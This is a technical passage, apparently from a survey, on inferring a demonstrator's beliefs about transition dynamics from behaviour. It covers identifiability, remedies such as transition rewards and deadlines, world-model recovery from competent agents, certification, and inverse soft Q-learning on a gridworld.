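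Many other models also fit. The observer can conclude that q₁ is at most 56% and q₂ at most 86%, but the remaining pairs cover 39% of all conceivable pairs. These models all lead to the same inference about rewards on states, but the ambiguity matters if the observer wants to correct the person's beliefs or predict behaviour when the reward takes another form.

Tasks with known rewards can also leave the noise scale σ undetermined. Suppose button 0 at the panel always leads to state 1. Somebody who thinks that button 1 works half the time (with σ = 1) then behaves like somebody who is certain that it works but chooses more noisily (with σ = 2). The log-ratio is half the reward for state 2 in both cases, so changing that reward cannot distinguish them.

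### Knowing what one action is believed to do

The most direct remedy is to learn what the demonstrator believes about one action. If that action serves as the baseline, T_0 is known, and every other table follows from T_a = T_0 + M_a(I − γT_0). Any action will do, since the choice of baseline was arbitrary. For example, an observer who learns that the demonstrator expects action 0 to lead to state 2 with chances of 20% and 60% can rule out model B and calculate the demonstrator's beliefs about action 1.

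The nearest published parallel is an econometrics paper, *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (2018). An, Hu and Xiao drop the assumption of rational expectations and ask when choices alone reveal what people believe. Their problem is harder because the rewards are also largely unknown. Their equations likewise link choices to differences in beliefs between actions. When the demonstrator's situation has no end date, they assume that the observer knows the beliefs about one action in every state. On the grid, those beliefs would be the same 2,352 numbers that state rewards leave open.

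They also need a substitute for several tasks. They use an additional state variable, such as an economy-wide condition, that enters the reward linearly and whose behaviour the person understands correctly. Changes in this variable alter the reward while the unknown beliefs stay the same.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, describes a related result for firms that may misjudge their rivals. If an observer can estimate a firm's beliefs at two values of one suitable variable, they can infer the rest of its beliefs and its payoffs. Researchers applied this result to the numbers of McDonald's and Burger King outlets in the UK and found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased.

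The observer could learn what the person believes about one action by asking them, or could use an action whose effect is hard to mistake, such as leaving the controls alone. Either method could go wrong without the observer being able to detect the error from the data. If the person holds model B and the observer wrongly assumes model A's figures for action 0, the calculation returns model A's figures for action 1 and fits every press perfectly. Rawat and Rust identify the same problem in reward inference, where analysts commonly assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. They call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value gives wrong rewards and wrong predictions about new environments even when the fit to observed choices is perfect.

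### Paying for one particular transition

Another way to learn about the baseline action is to reward its outcome directly. Suppose the person receives a reward of 1 when action 0 takes them from state 1 to state 2, and 0 otherwise. The expected immediate reward for action 0 in state 1 is then the probability they assign to it leading to state 2, which is 0.2 under model A and 0.3 under model B. This reward cannot be written as f(s,a) + g(s′), so the invariance fails. The person now chooses action 1 in state 1 with probability 44.4% under A and 41.6% under B.

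In IRL, a reward on a transition that the demonstrator thinks impossible is a hazard because it stays hidden from the observer. Rewards like this are useful when the observer sets them, because the demonstrator's reaction then shows how likely they think the transition is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also find that letting rewards depend on the whole transition reveals structure that an analysis of state-and-action rewards misses.

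Detecting a gap of 2.8 percentage points takes a lot of data. Suppose the observer sets a cut-off between the two predictions and wants at most a 5% chance of error whichever model is right. The observer then needs about [1.645 × (0.497 + 0.493) / 0.0278]² ≈ 3,400 presses in state 1, or nearly an hour at one press a second. Here 0.497 and 0.493 are the standard deviations of a single press under A and B. Presses in state 2 add almost nothing, because the two predictions there differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

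If the transition earns 10 instead of 1, the predictions become 8.5% and 2.6%, and only about 150 presses are needed to tell the models apart. But at a payment of 100, the person would almost never take action 1 in state 1 under either model, so the observer would see no difference between them. The best payment makes the person clearly prefer one action but still leaves some errors to count.

On the grid, one task can reward many transitions at once, but it still supplies 147 equations. Based on the number of equations alone, 16 more tasks that reward suitably different transitions could determine the remaining 2,352 free numbers.

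### Endings and deadlines

So far, no state has ended a task. If reaching a state does end the task, that state's U is just its reward. Its γV term drops out, along with the demonstrator's beliefs about what would happen next from there. This changes the contrast matrix, so a task that ends at some state gives the observer a different combination of the same beliefs.

The endings have to differ between tasks. If the same state ends every task, a single modified contrast matrix applies to all of them, and the earlier proof still works with small changes. In the two-state example, a task with no ending gives two equations, and tasks that end in state 2 and state 1 give one more each. These four equations determine the four believed chances in model A exactly.

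Many ordinary tasks have this feature without anyone planning it. In the steering task of Reddy and colleagues, for example, an episode ends when the point reaches its target, and the target changes from task to task. This helps an observer only if the fitted model also ends the episode at the target.

A deadline also changes the equations, even when rewards depend only on the state. On the last step, choices reflect only the immediate effect of each action because nothing follows. With a reward of 1 for entering state 2, the chance of action 1 in state 1 is then 59.9% under model A and 62.2% under model B. With two steps left, the chances are 61.2% and 61.4%, so almost all the evidence for telling the models apart comes from the final step.

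An and colleagues rely on this kind of variation over time. As a deadline approaches, a person's choices change while their beliefs stay fixed, so each period serves as another task. Under certain conditions on how much the beliefs and choices vary, the observer needs to know the beliefs about one action in just one state, or 48 numbers on the grid instead of 2,352. They suggest that this might be an extreme state, and cite survey evidence that people's estimates of their own survival match the actuarial figures by age 68. Their general result needs data from at least 2|S| consecutive periods, which would be 98 on the grid. If the observer knows the beliefs about one action in every state and also sees the final period, |S| − 1 periods are enough, the same as the minimum number of tasks.

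The demonstrator's beliefs about one state must still come from a source other than its choices. Raising all four chances in model A by 10 percentage points gives 30%, 70%, 70% and 90%. At every stage, this raises the value of both actions in both states by the same amount, so no choice changes, with or without a deadline. A drift towards state 2 that no action affects therefore cannot show up in choices when the reward depends only on the state entered and every episode lasts equally long.

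This table compares the remedies on models A and B. The last column gives the approximate number of presses in state 1 needed to tell the models apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

| Task | Action 1 in state 1 under A | Under B | Presses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering state 2, no ending | 61.4% | 61.4% | No number is enough |
| 1 for entering state 2, which ends the task | 52.2% | 52.5% | 350,000 |
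| 10 for entering state 2, which ends the task | 92.3% | 94.1% | 2,200 |
| 1 for entering state 2, last step before a deadline | 59.9% | 62.2% | 4,600 |
| 1 for reaching state 2 by action 0 from state 1 | 44.4% | 41.6% | 3,400 |
| 10 for reaching state 2 by action 0 from state 1 | 8.5% | 2.6% | 150 |

A remedy that works with unlimited data may thus be useless in an experiment, and the size of the reward can matter as much as its form. The press counts are also optimistic, because they assume that the observer has only two candidate models and knows σ and γ, and that the demonstrator is exactly soft-optimal.

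### When probabilities leave no room

The proof of ambiguity required every entry of T′_a to be at least zero. For some beliefs, no alternative meets this condition, as in the earlier example of the person at the panel who is certain what each button does.

More generally, *if a demonstrator believes that every action has a certain outcome, and that in every state at least two actions lead to different places, then no other dynamics have the same contrast matrices.* To see why, suppose that T′ does have the same contrast matrices. Then T′_a = T_a + F − γT_aF for every action a, including the baseline, where F = (I − γT_0)⁻¹(P′ − T_0) is a single table whose rows sum to zero. If action a is certain to lead from s to n, the alternative model gives any state x other than n the probability F(s,x) − γF(n,x). This cannot be negative, so F(s,x) is at least γF(n,x).

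In every state, some action leads somewhere other than x. Following such actions for k steps shows that F(s,x) is at least γᵏ times some other entry of F. This bound shrinks to zero as k grows, so no entry of F can be negative. Since each row of F sums to zero, every entry is zero, and the alternative model is the same as the original.

On the grid, the simulated users of Reddy and colleagues hold beliefs of this kind, since they think each press has one certain result and every square offers at least two destinations. With 48 suitably different state rewards and unlimited data, all 2,352 leftover numbers would be determined. Unlike Adamczyk's method for deterministic environments, this argument does not require the observer to assume that the beliefs are certain, because the observer can tell that from the contrast matrices.

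This argument can fail when the person is even slightly uncertain. If the person at the panel with γ = 0.9 is 95% sure of each button, they believe that button 1 leads to state 2 95% of the time and button 0 does so 5% of the time. The contrast is then 0.9 extra visits instead of 1. Somebody would behave in exactly the same way if they believed that button 1 takes them from state 1 to state 2 only 47% of the time and always keeps them in state 2, while button 0 never takes them from state 1 to state 2 but keeps them in state 2 53% of the time. So 5% doubt is enough for the same behaviour to fit probabilities that differ by nearly 50 percentage points. Errors in an estimated contrast matrix have a similar effect, so an observer with limited data can't rely on this argument even when the person is certain.

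Most researchers restrict the model from the start. Reddy and colleagues described the steering user's beliefs with eight numbers. For a lunar landing game, they drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and allowed only weighted mixtures of those. On the grid, they also tried an "action intent" restriction, which requires each button to act like a mixture of the four real moves. That leaves three free numbers for each square and button, or 588 in all. By the count, four tasks could supply that many.

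Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Anderson and colleagues estimated what professional tennis servers believe about how serve direction affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could treat the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, but they still had to restrict the form of the beliefs.

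## Can a dynamics model be read from an agent that pursues many goals?

Richens and colleagues assume only that an agent succeeds nearly as often as possible at a wide range of goals, not that it follows the soft-optimal model of choice. They prove that the agent's choices then determine the real dynamics to within a known error, and they conclude that a machine could not become generally capable without learning how its environment works. Under a different assumption, the same procedure recovers what an agent believes, even if its beliefs are false.

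They call the result of the procedure a *world model*. Here the term means only a table of estimated transition probabilities, but researchers also use it for video generators, learned simulators and much else, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

### Goals, depth and competence

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent always knows which state it is in. The setting has no reward function and no discount. The agent receives a goal and either achieves it or fails.

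A simple goal specifies which states or actions are acceptable and when one of them must occur: now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence is several simple goals in a fixed order, and its *depth* is the number of goals it contains. An *either-or goal* consists of more than one sequence, and the agent succeeds by completing any of them. Its depth is that of the longest sequence. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repair takes ten prescribed steps, the goal has depth ten. A competent robot will look for an engineer when the repair is unlikely to work, so its choice gives some information about the repair's chance of success.

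Competence has two parameters, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If δ = 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 40% of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent goes wrong. The original theorem also assumes a deterministic agent, which always takes the same action given the same goal and history.

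Each choice by a deterministic agent still gives only an inequality, but the observer can now design the goals so that the inequalities bound a probability more and more tightly from above and below.

### Reading a probability from a switch

Suppose an agent is at a two-button panel, in state 2, and the observer wants to know P, the chance that button 1 leads from state 1 to state 2. The recovery algorithm works like this:

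1. Fix a number of trials, N, say 10. In each trial the agent goes to state 1, presses button 1 there and lands somewhere.
2. Pick a count k and offer an either-or goal. The agent can press button 1 straight away and then complete ten trials of which *at most k* end in state 2. Or it can press button 0 straight away and then complete ten trials of which *more than k* end in state 2.
3. Record the first press. It commits the agent, because only one of the two alternatives can succeed after it.
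4. Raise k from zero and find the value k* at which the first press switches from button 0 to button 1.
5. Divide k* by N to estimate P.

If P is 30%, the agent has a 62% chance of more than two successes in ten trials, so at k = 2 it should press button 0. At k = 3 the chance of staying within the limit is 65%, so it should press button 1. Dividing the switch point of 3 by the ten trials gives an estimate of 30%. (The published algorithm subtracts half a trial before dividing, which would give 25%.) In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes.

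A less competent agent, with δ = 0.5, may choose the worse alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In this example, it could switch only at 2, 3 or 4.

The trials never have to take place, since the observer needs only the first press. But with N = 100, an observer who halves the range of k each time needs about seven choices per probability. The 49-square grid has 9,408 free numbers, so it would take about 66,000 choices, which a program could make but no person would.

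### How accurate the estimate is

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues bounds the error for each transition:

|estimate − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each trial uses two simple goals, one for the press and one for its outcome. The opening press adds one more, so N trials make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.10 at n = 51 and 0.05 at n = 201. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) must maintain that rate on goals up to depth 2,001 for the bound to fall to 0.05.

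For a perfect agent, the formula overestimates the error. The median number of successes is always within one trial of the average, so the true error is at most 1/N, or 0.04 at n = 51 and 0.01 at n = 201. When δ is small, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

An agent's knowledge of rare events is hard to infer from its behaviour. If P is 0.1%, a hundred trials will most likely contain no success, and a perfect agent behaves exactly as it would if P were zero. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited depth need not learn such transitions. An observer therefore could not tell whether the agent knows about an unlikely accident.

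Although the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, the proof uses only about n of them for each transition.

### Why immediate goals are not enough

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero, and Theorem 2 shows that no better method would help. If an agent is guaranteed to be optimal only for goals it must achieve on the next step, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

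Suppose all the actions had identical effects. Every action would then be optimal for every immediate goal, so any choice the agent made would be optimal. Because this holds whatever those effects are, any value of P from 0 to 1 fits the agent's choices.

As with the perfect planner at the panel, the policy still shows which action is more likely to reach a given state, but it doesn't limit either probability individually. An either-or goal doesn't help, because "reach state 2 or state 3 next" is one immediate goal with two acceptable states.

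### Why these goals reveal what state rewards cannot

With state rewards, the demonstrator only ever compares one action with another, so the baseline action's effects remain undetermined. The algorithm's goals instead offer the agent two alternatives that require the same action in the same state but differ in how often a particular transition must follow. The opening press only shows which alternative the agent has chosen. Where it leads doesn't matter, because the agent can get back to the required state from anywhere and has no deadline. The choice therefore depends on P alone, and not on the effects of other actions.

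The previous section described two models that predict the same behaviour for every state reward. Action 0 leads from state 1 to state 2 with probability 20% under model A and 30% under model B. With ten trials of action 0 in state 1 and k = 2, a person can choose between "at most two" and "more than two" transitions to state 2. Someone who believes model A gives "at most two" a 68% chance and should choose it, while someone who believes model B gives it 38% and should choose "more than two". A single choice therefore distinguishes the two models, provided that δ, measured by the person's own beliefs, is below 0.38. The same choice would also reveal a shift of ten percentage points in all four of model A's chances, which no choice under state rewards would reveal.

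With a reward of 1 for that transition, it took about 3,400 presses to tell the two models apart. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that the agent reliably takes the better alternative, whereas the agent in the reward-of-1 case was assumed to be soft-optimal.

In effect, the observer is offering bets on how often a button works. The method is less natural for people than for machines, because a person would have to judge whether, say, more than 40 successes in 100 trials is likely. Someone who knows exactly how the button behaves but is bad at this kind of arithmetic would appear to have false beliefs about it.

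### Real dynamics or believed dynamics?

At the panel with crossed wires, the person is certain that button 1 leads to state 2, but it leads to state 1. Offered ten trials of button 1 in state 1, they will bet on more than k successes for every k up to 9, so the algorithm will return a probability of 100% when the real probability is zero. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the person would fail at every one of those goals, which makes their δ 1 and puts them outside the theorem's scope.

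The theorem recovers the real dynamics because it assumes the agent is near-optimal in the real world. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is near-optimal under its *own* model, meaning that its policy's success probability under that model is at least (1 − δ) times the highest any policy could have. The same proof holds, and the algorithm now returns the agent's model to within the same error. For the person at the panel, it correctly returns a belief in 100%.

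The output is the same under both assumptions, so the observer has to decide what it describes. An observer can measure success in the real world, but consistency with a private model is harder to check because the model is unknown. Some partial checks are possible. As k rises, the first action should switch only once, apart from some wavering near the median, and the probabilities recovered for one action in one state should add up to about 1. An agent that fails these checks badly is not acting on a single model, though passing them doesn't prove that it is.

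Older results, such as Savage's, also assign beliefs to anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules. Richens and colleagues object that such a result might assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, which needn't have learned anything. Their own claim is only that the information is present in the policy, and the agent may not consult anything like a model when it acts.

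Their experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Each simulated agent built a model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and planned with it. They then used a simplified algorithm to estimate the real dynamics from the agent's choices alone. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee of accuracy. The average error was still low for the better-trained agents. It fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%.

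That trend compares agents with different amounts of experience. Asking the same agent about deeper goals soon stopped helping, as these average errors show:

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

(The paper describes these as averages over all transitions. They probably cover only outcomes that can occur, since two probability distributions over 20 states can't differ by more than 0.1 per state on average.)

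Most likely, the algorithm was converging on the agent's own model, and the remaining error came from that model. Twenty times as much experience cut this error by a factor of five, close to the √20 ≈ 4.5 expected from estimating frequencies with more data. If this explanation is right, the experiment is also evidence that the method recovers beliefs, though the researchers reported errors only against the real dynamics. The test favoured the method, because these agents planned perfectly with the models they had.

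### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

The theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and that it can see the state, which excludes many demonstrators. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If the agent randomises, the observer looks for the count at which the agent's more frequent first action changes. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives achieves at least half the best possible success rate on every such goal, yet the observer learns nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the bound on it is looser. With 100 trials, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.087, compared with 0.056 for a deterministic agent.

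This version covers some soft-optimal choices. Suppose somebody values success at 1 and picks between the two alternatives by the softmax rule with σ = 1. As long as they go on to complete the trials, their success rate on these goals is at least 72% of the best possible, so δ is about 0.28. Cifuentes proves that an agent moving entirely at random after the first action does as well as any other, because the goals have no deadline and the agent eventually reaches every required state.

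The same fact explains why the theorem still holds under *partial observability*, where the agent observes only partial information about the state, or none. An agent that can't tell one state from another can still be optimal if it makes the right first choice and then wanders. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and explains that the goals are defined by the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing any of the dynamics. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might not hold if delay were penalised.

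A separate theorem in the same paper uses much simpler goals. Writing out an either-or goal with N trials in full means listing every possible order of successes and failures, about 34 million sequences for N = 25. Cifuentes instead has the agent choose between a run of r successes and a run of m failures. If P is 30%, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34% likely) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (24% likely). Those two choices alone show that P is between 27.6% and 31.8%.

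With such goals, the error falls as log n/n, faster than 1/√n, even for a fixed δ below one half. Each extra trial multiplies the probability of a run by a constant, so a given tolerance can move the switch by only a few trials, whereas in Theorem 1 it can move the switch by a number that grows as √N. Cifuentes proves the faster rate only for deterministic agents in fully observed environments.

The faster rate, however, requires the agent to choose sensibly between events that will almost certainly never happen. If P = 0.5, a run of 100 successes has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so nobody could check the agent's competence by counting how often it succeeds. The goals in Theorem 1 don't have this problem, because the better alternative always has at least an even chance.

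### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (*World Models in Pieces*, 2026) question whether broad competence is a realistic assumption. They show that an agent whose action depends only on the current state and the goal must be optimal to stay within any fixed failure rate at every depth. If it falls 1% short of the best possible success rate on one goal, the observer can demand that goal 69 times in a row, and the agent's success rate on the whole sequence drops below half of the best possible.

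This weakens a remark by Richens and colleagues that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it keeps to that rate at great enough depth, since few agents could do so. Theorem 1 still holds at any given depth. Its proof needs competence only on the counting goals, so a repeated weakness elsewhere does not affect the proof.

Lu and colleagues propose to certify transitions separately. For each one, they offer a choice between exactly r successes in N trials and exactly r + 1, for every r from 0 to N − 1. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, each choice puts an upper or lower limit on P. The procedure certifies the transition if a trusted reference value of P falls within all the limits. For a certified transition and δ below one half, the error is at most

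1 / [2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The table compares this with the other bounds for 100 trials and P = 0.5.

| Failure rate δ | Theorem 1, deterministic agent | Cifuentes's extension to randomising agents | Certified transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 0.4 | 0.065 | 0.117 | 0.525 |

Certification gives by far the best guarantee for a nearly perfect agent, but its guarantee is useless at δ = 0.4. More trials don't fix this, because the second term of the bound doesn't depend on N. Getting exactly 50 successes is almost as likely as getting exactly 51, so with even a modest tolerance the agent can choose wrongly over a wide range of r.

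In their simulations, the error for certified transitions fell as the number of trials rose, while the error for the rest stayed high. They also built a maze with 625 states and placed a key and a door at certified transitions. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

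Certification is of limited use for studying an agent's beliefs because it needs a reference value, so the observer must already know the real transition probabilities, at least approximately. It then identifies the transitions that the agent has right. The transitions that fail are the interesting ones, but Lu and colleagues make no claim about them because they can't tell whether a false model or bad planning caused the failure.

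They also prove that when an agent performs badly on a whole set of goals, one can construct false dynamics under which the same policy counts as competent. An observer who wants the real dynamics therefore risks explaining away failure by inferring false ones. An observer who suspects that the demonstrator has mistaken beliefs about the dynamics is looking for such a model, but its existence is no evidence that the demonstrator believes it.

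## How is a dynamics model fitted to demonstrations from several tasks?

Goals about counts of successes suit a program, which an observer can ask thousands of hypothetical questions. With a person, the observer is more likely to have a record of what they did in several ordinary tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues designed *inverse soft Q-learning* for such records. The algorithm fits one dynamics model to all the tasks at once, assuming the demonstrator is soft-optimal, has fixed beliefs and chooses from a finite set of actions.

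### One dynamics model, many Q-functions

The most direct approach would be to guess the dynamics, solve the soft Bellman equation for every task, compare the predicted choices with the observed ones, and adjust the guess. Researchers often fit rewards similarly. Rawat and Rust point out that this requires solving the planning problem repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. On the 49-square grid, one round of updates to a task's Q-values takes about 4 × 49² ≈ 9,600 multiplications. With γ = 0.99, shrinking the error a thousandfold takes nearly 700 rounds, and the observer would have to repeat this for every task after every adjustment.

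Inverse soft Q-learning instead treats the Q-values as unknowns and fits them alongside the dynamics. Each task i has its own Q-function, Q_i, because its reward R_i is different, but all the tasks share one dynamics model, T. With 49 tasks on the grid, there are 49 × 196 = 9,604 Q-values to fit, plus the 9,408 free numbers in T.

The algorithm looks for the values that make the observed actions most likely, on the condition that every Q_i satisfies the soft Bellman equation. The *Bellman error* measures how far a Q-value is from satisfying it:

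δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − sum over s′ of T(s′|s,a) × [R_i(s,a,s′) + γV_i(s′)]

Ideally, this error would be zero for every task, state and action. Without this condition, any dynamics model would fit the demonstrations equally well, because the likelihood of the actions depends only on the Q-values.

A constraint with thousands of parts is awkward to enforce exactly, so Reddy and colleagues use the *penalty method*, which adds the squared errors to the quantity they minimise:

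cost = sum over observed pairs (s,a) in all tasks of −log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) × sum over i, s and a of δ_i(s,a)²

Here π_i is the softmax of Q_i, and the observer chooses the number ρ. The Adam optimiser adjusts the Q-values and the dynamics in small steps that tend to lower the loss.

The observed actions influence the dynamics only through the Bellman errors. With U_i(s′) = R_i + γV_i(s′), a small gradient-descent step changes T(s′|s,a) in proportion to ρ times the sum over tasks of δ_i(s,a)U_i(s′), and the probabilities must then be rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose someone often presses "up" when the target is to the east and rarely when it is to the west. To fit these presses, the optimiser raises the Q-value of "up" in the eastern task, making δ positive, and lowers it in the western task, making δ negative. Squares to the east have a high U in the eastern task and a low U in the western task,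 so both errors move probability eastwards, and the fitted model gradually comes to predict that "up" leads east.

### How heavily to weight the penalty

A small example illustrates the effect of ρ. Suppose a person in state 1 at the two-button panel cares only about the next state (γ = 0). They believe that button 0 always leads to state 1 and that button 1 leads to state 2 half the time. The observer knows the first belief and wants to infer the second. In one task, state 2 earns a reward of 1, and the person presses button 1 in 622 of 1,000 presses. In a second task, state 1 earns the reward, and the observer sees only ten presses, seven of them on button 0.

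Taken alone, the first task gives an estimate of log(622/378), or 50%, and the second gives log(7/3), or 85%. The second estimate is too high because of ordinary luck in a small sample. Minimising the cost exactly gives these combined estimates:

| Weight ρ | Estimated chance that button 1 leads to state 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 67% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 20 | 55% |
| 200 | 51% |
| Bellman equation enforced exactly | 50% |

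When ρ is too small, the Q-values for each task match the choices in that task, including any chance variation. The fitted dynamics are then a compromise that gives ten presses as much weight as a thousand. In effect, the observer first estimates how the person chooses and then fits beliefs to those estimates. Econometricians use such two-step methods on purpose, but they have to be careful with choices they have seen only a few times.

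A very large ρ makes the minimum of the objective hard to reach, although in theory it moves that minimum closer to the exact answer. Any step that changes the dynamics without matching changes in all the Q-values creates Bellman errors, and a large ρ penalises those errors so heavily that only tiny steps lower the objective. The optimiser can spend a long time near Q-values that agree with the initial dynamics estimate but fit the behaviour badly. If the Q-functions are too simple to satisfy the Bellman equation, a large ρ also worsens the fit to behaviour at the minimum itself.

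Reddy and colleagues set ρ to 0.002 on the grid and 2 in their steering task, and did not vary it in either experiment. These values are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the effect of ρ depends on the size of the rewards and the amount of data. They had a thousand demonstrations per task, so most of their choice frequencies would have been accurate, but the danger remains for squares the demonstrator seldom visits and buttons it seldom presses.

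One conference reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues called the penalty method simple but inefficient and unstable. The reviewer would have preferred to derive both the model of the demonstrator and the fitting objective from a single optimisation problem.

A small Bellman error also doesn't guarantee accurate Q-values. In an example from Rawat and Rust, adding a constant C to every value produces an error of only (1 − γ)C. With γ = 0.99, values that are all 10 too high have Bellman errors of 0.1. This does no harm if the task never ends, because neither choices nor inferred beliefs depend on the overall level of the values. But if the task ends at the target, the value of reaching it is fixed, and raising all the other values by 10 makes the target look 9.9 less attractive by comparison. Only the presses that reach the target would then have a large Bellman error.

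### Continuous states

In a task such as steering a point around a screen, position and speed can take infinitely many values. The sum over states in the penalty and the average over next states in each Bellman error then become integrals that nobody can calculate exactly. Reddy and colleagues approximate each one differently.

To compute the penalty, they check the Bellman equation only at a sample of states and actions, which they collect by running a random policy in the real environment. The sample should include the kinds of state that matter to the demonstrator, but a random policy may not reach them. In the steering task, each key press changes the speed by 0.01 in one of four directions. By a rough calculation, a random run that starts in the middle of the arena leaves it after about 25 steps, with a typical speed of around 0.035 along each axis. A demonstrator who holds down one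 key for seven steps reaches twice that speed along one axis. Missing the fast states matters less when the same few parameters describe the dynamics everywhere, because slow states then provide evidence about fast ones too.

One reviewer expected uniform sampling to give highly variable results. Another pointed out that the choice of random policy affects the sample considerably, and that the paper did not specify which policy it used.

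To avoid averaging over next states, Reddy and colleagues assume that the demonstrator expects one certain outcome from each action. A reviewer objected that people seem to take uncertainty into account when they act. If a demonstrator does so, the assumption can distort the beliefs inferred from their behaviour. Suppose someone on a cliff path thinks a step forward has a 10% chance of ending in a fall. If U is 5 for a safe step and −10 for a fall, the step is worth 3.5 to them. A deterministic model can match this value only by predicting that the step is certain to lead somewhere with a U of 3.5, perhaps a spot further back on the path. The observer would then wrongly infer that the person believes steps are short, when they are actually afraid of falling.

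Reddy and colleagues mention instead estimating the average by sampling possible next states. Their simulations do not show how much the assumption worsens the results, because all the simulated users had deterministic beliefs.

### Restricting beliefs to real moves

Reddy and colleagues write their action intent restriction, under which each button acts like a mixture of the real moves, as a *prior* on the dynamics:

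T(s′|s,a) = sum over a_int of T_real(s′|s,a_int) × f(a_int|s,a)

T_real is the real dynamics, which the observer must already know, and a_int is an intended action. The function f gives the probability that a person who takes action a in state s intends the real effect of a_int. If a person presses "left" because they think it moves them down, f("down"|s,"left") is 1. The observer fits f and calculates T from it.

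On the grid, f has three free numbers for each square and button, instead of 48. Letcher and colleagues prove a related result for an observer who can read an agent's Q-values. If each action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 generic goals are enough to identify the dynamics when the observer knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 are enough when the observer doesn't. For a grid where each move leads to one of four neighbouring squares, three goals are enough with that knowledge and seven without it, compared with 49 if an action might lead anywhere.

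Despite its name, the prior is a hard restriction that no amount of evidence can overturn. It allows any confusion about which button does what, including uncertainty between several moves, but many other false beliefs lie outside it:

- A person may think that a button moves them two squares, or that walking off one edge of the grid brings them back at the opposite edge. No single real move does either.
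- A person may ignore inertia. In the steering task, every key press leaves the current speed almost unchanged, so no mixture of real presses makes the point stop.
- A person may overestimate their control. In the gridworlds of Hong and colleagues, moves go astray 30% of the time. No mixture of those moves makes an outcome more likely than the most reliable one does, so the model can represent extra doubt but not extra confidence.

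The restriction is therefore safest when the observer has good reason to think that the person has merely confused the controls.

### Unscrambling the buttons on a grid

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on the 7 × 7 grid, where they could check every constraint and needed neither approximation. They used both simulated users with mixed-up buttons, one whose confusion was the same on every square and one whose confusion varied. Each task gave a large bonus for reaching its target, a smaller reward for moving closer to it, and a large penalty for leaving the grid.

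The researchers trained on between 1 and 49 tasks, using 1,000 demonstrations per task, each up to 100 steps long. They fitted the model with and without the action intent prior, and ran every condition with ten random seeds. They then measured how often the fitted model predicted the next square that the user expected, and whether it could help the user reach the target. In the second test, a program used the model to look up where the user expected a press to lead, then made the real move that went there.

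Accuracy rose with the number of tasks. The action intent prior also improved accuracy for the user whose confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects for the other user. The paper shows the accuracies only in plots, so getting exact figures would require rerunning the code. Reddy published the code with a warning that some notebook cells are out of order.

The mixed effects are puzzling, because the prior can represent both users' beliefs exactly. It also has a separate set of probabilities for each square, so the confusion can vary between squares. Reddy and colleagues do not explain why the second user was harder, but this user's demonstrations may have covered less of the grid. If "right" really moves the user left on one square, and the button it presses on the next square moves it back, the user can shuttle between the two for much of an episode.

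The grid is also an easier test than it looks, because it avoids the main difficulty of the general problem, that future value depends on the unknown beliefs. Somebody who has mixed up the buttons still thinks that every square offers the same four moves, but under different labels. Their values V_i are therefore the same as those of a person who knows the controls, and the observer could calculate them from the real dynamics alone. With V_i known, the policy gives the full Q-values and not just the differences between them.

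One reviewer suggested a simpler method along these lines. The observer would plan with the real dynamics to find the best move on each square, then count how often the person pressed each button when each move was best. This should work for both simulated users when one move is clearly best, but it would fail for a person whose false beliefs change which route looks best.

The same reviewer asked how the researchers had collected the demonstrations. A person who saw where each press led would start to work out the scrambling, and the algorithm can't handle changing beliefs. The reviewer raised the alternative of asking people for an action in each state without showing them what it did. This would also let the observer choose the states and cover the grid evenly.

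### Recovering a missing belief in inertia

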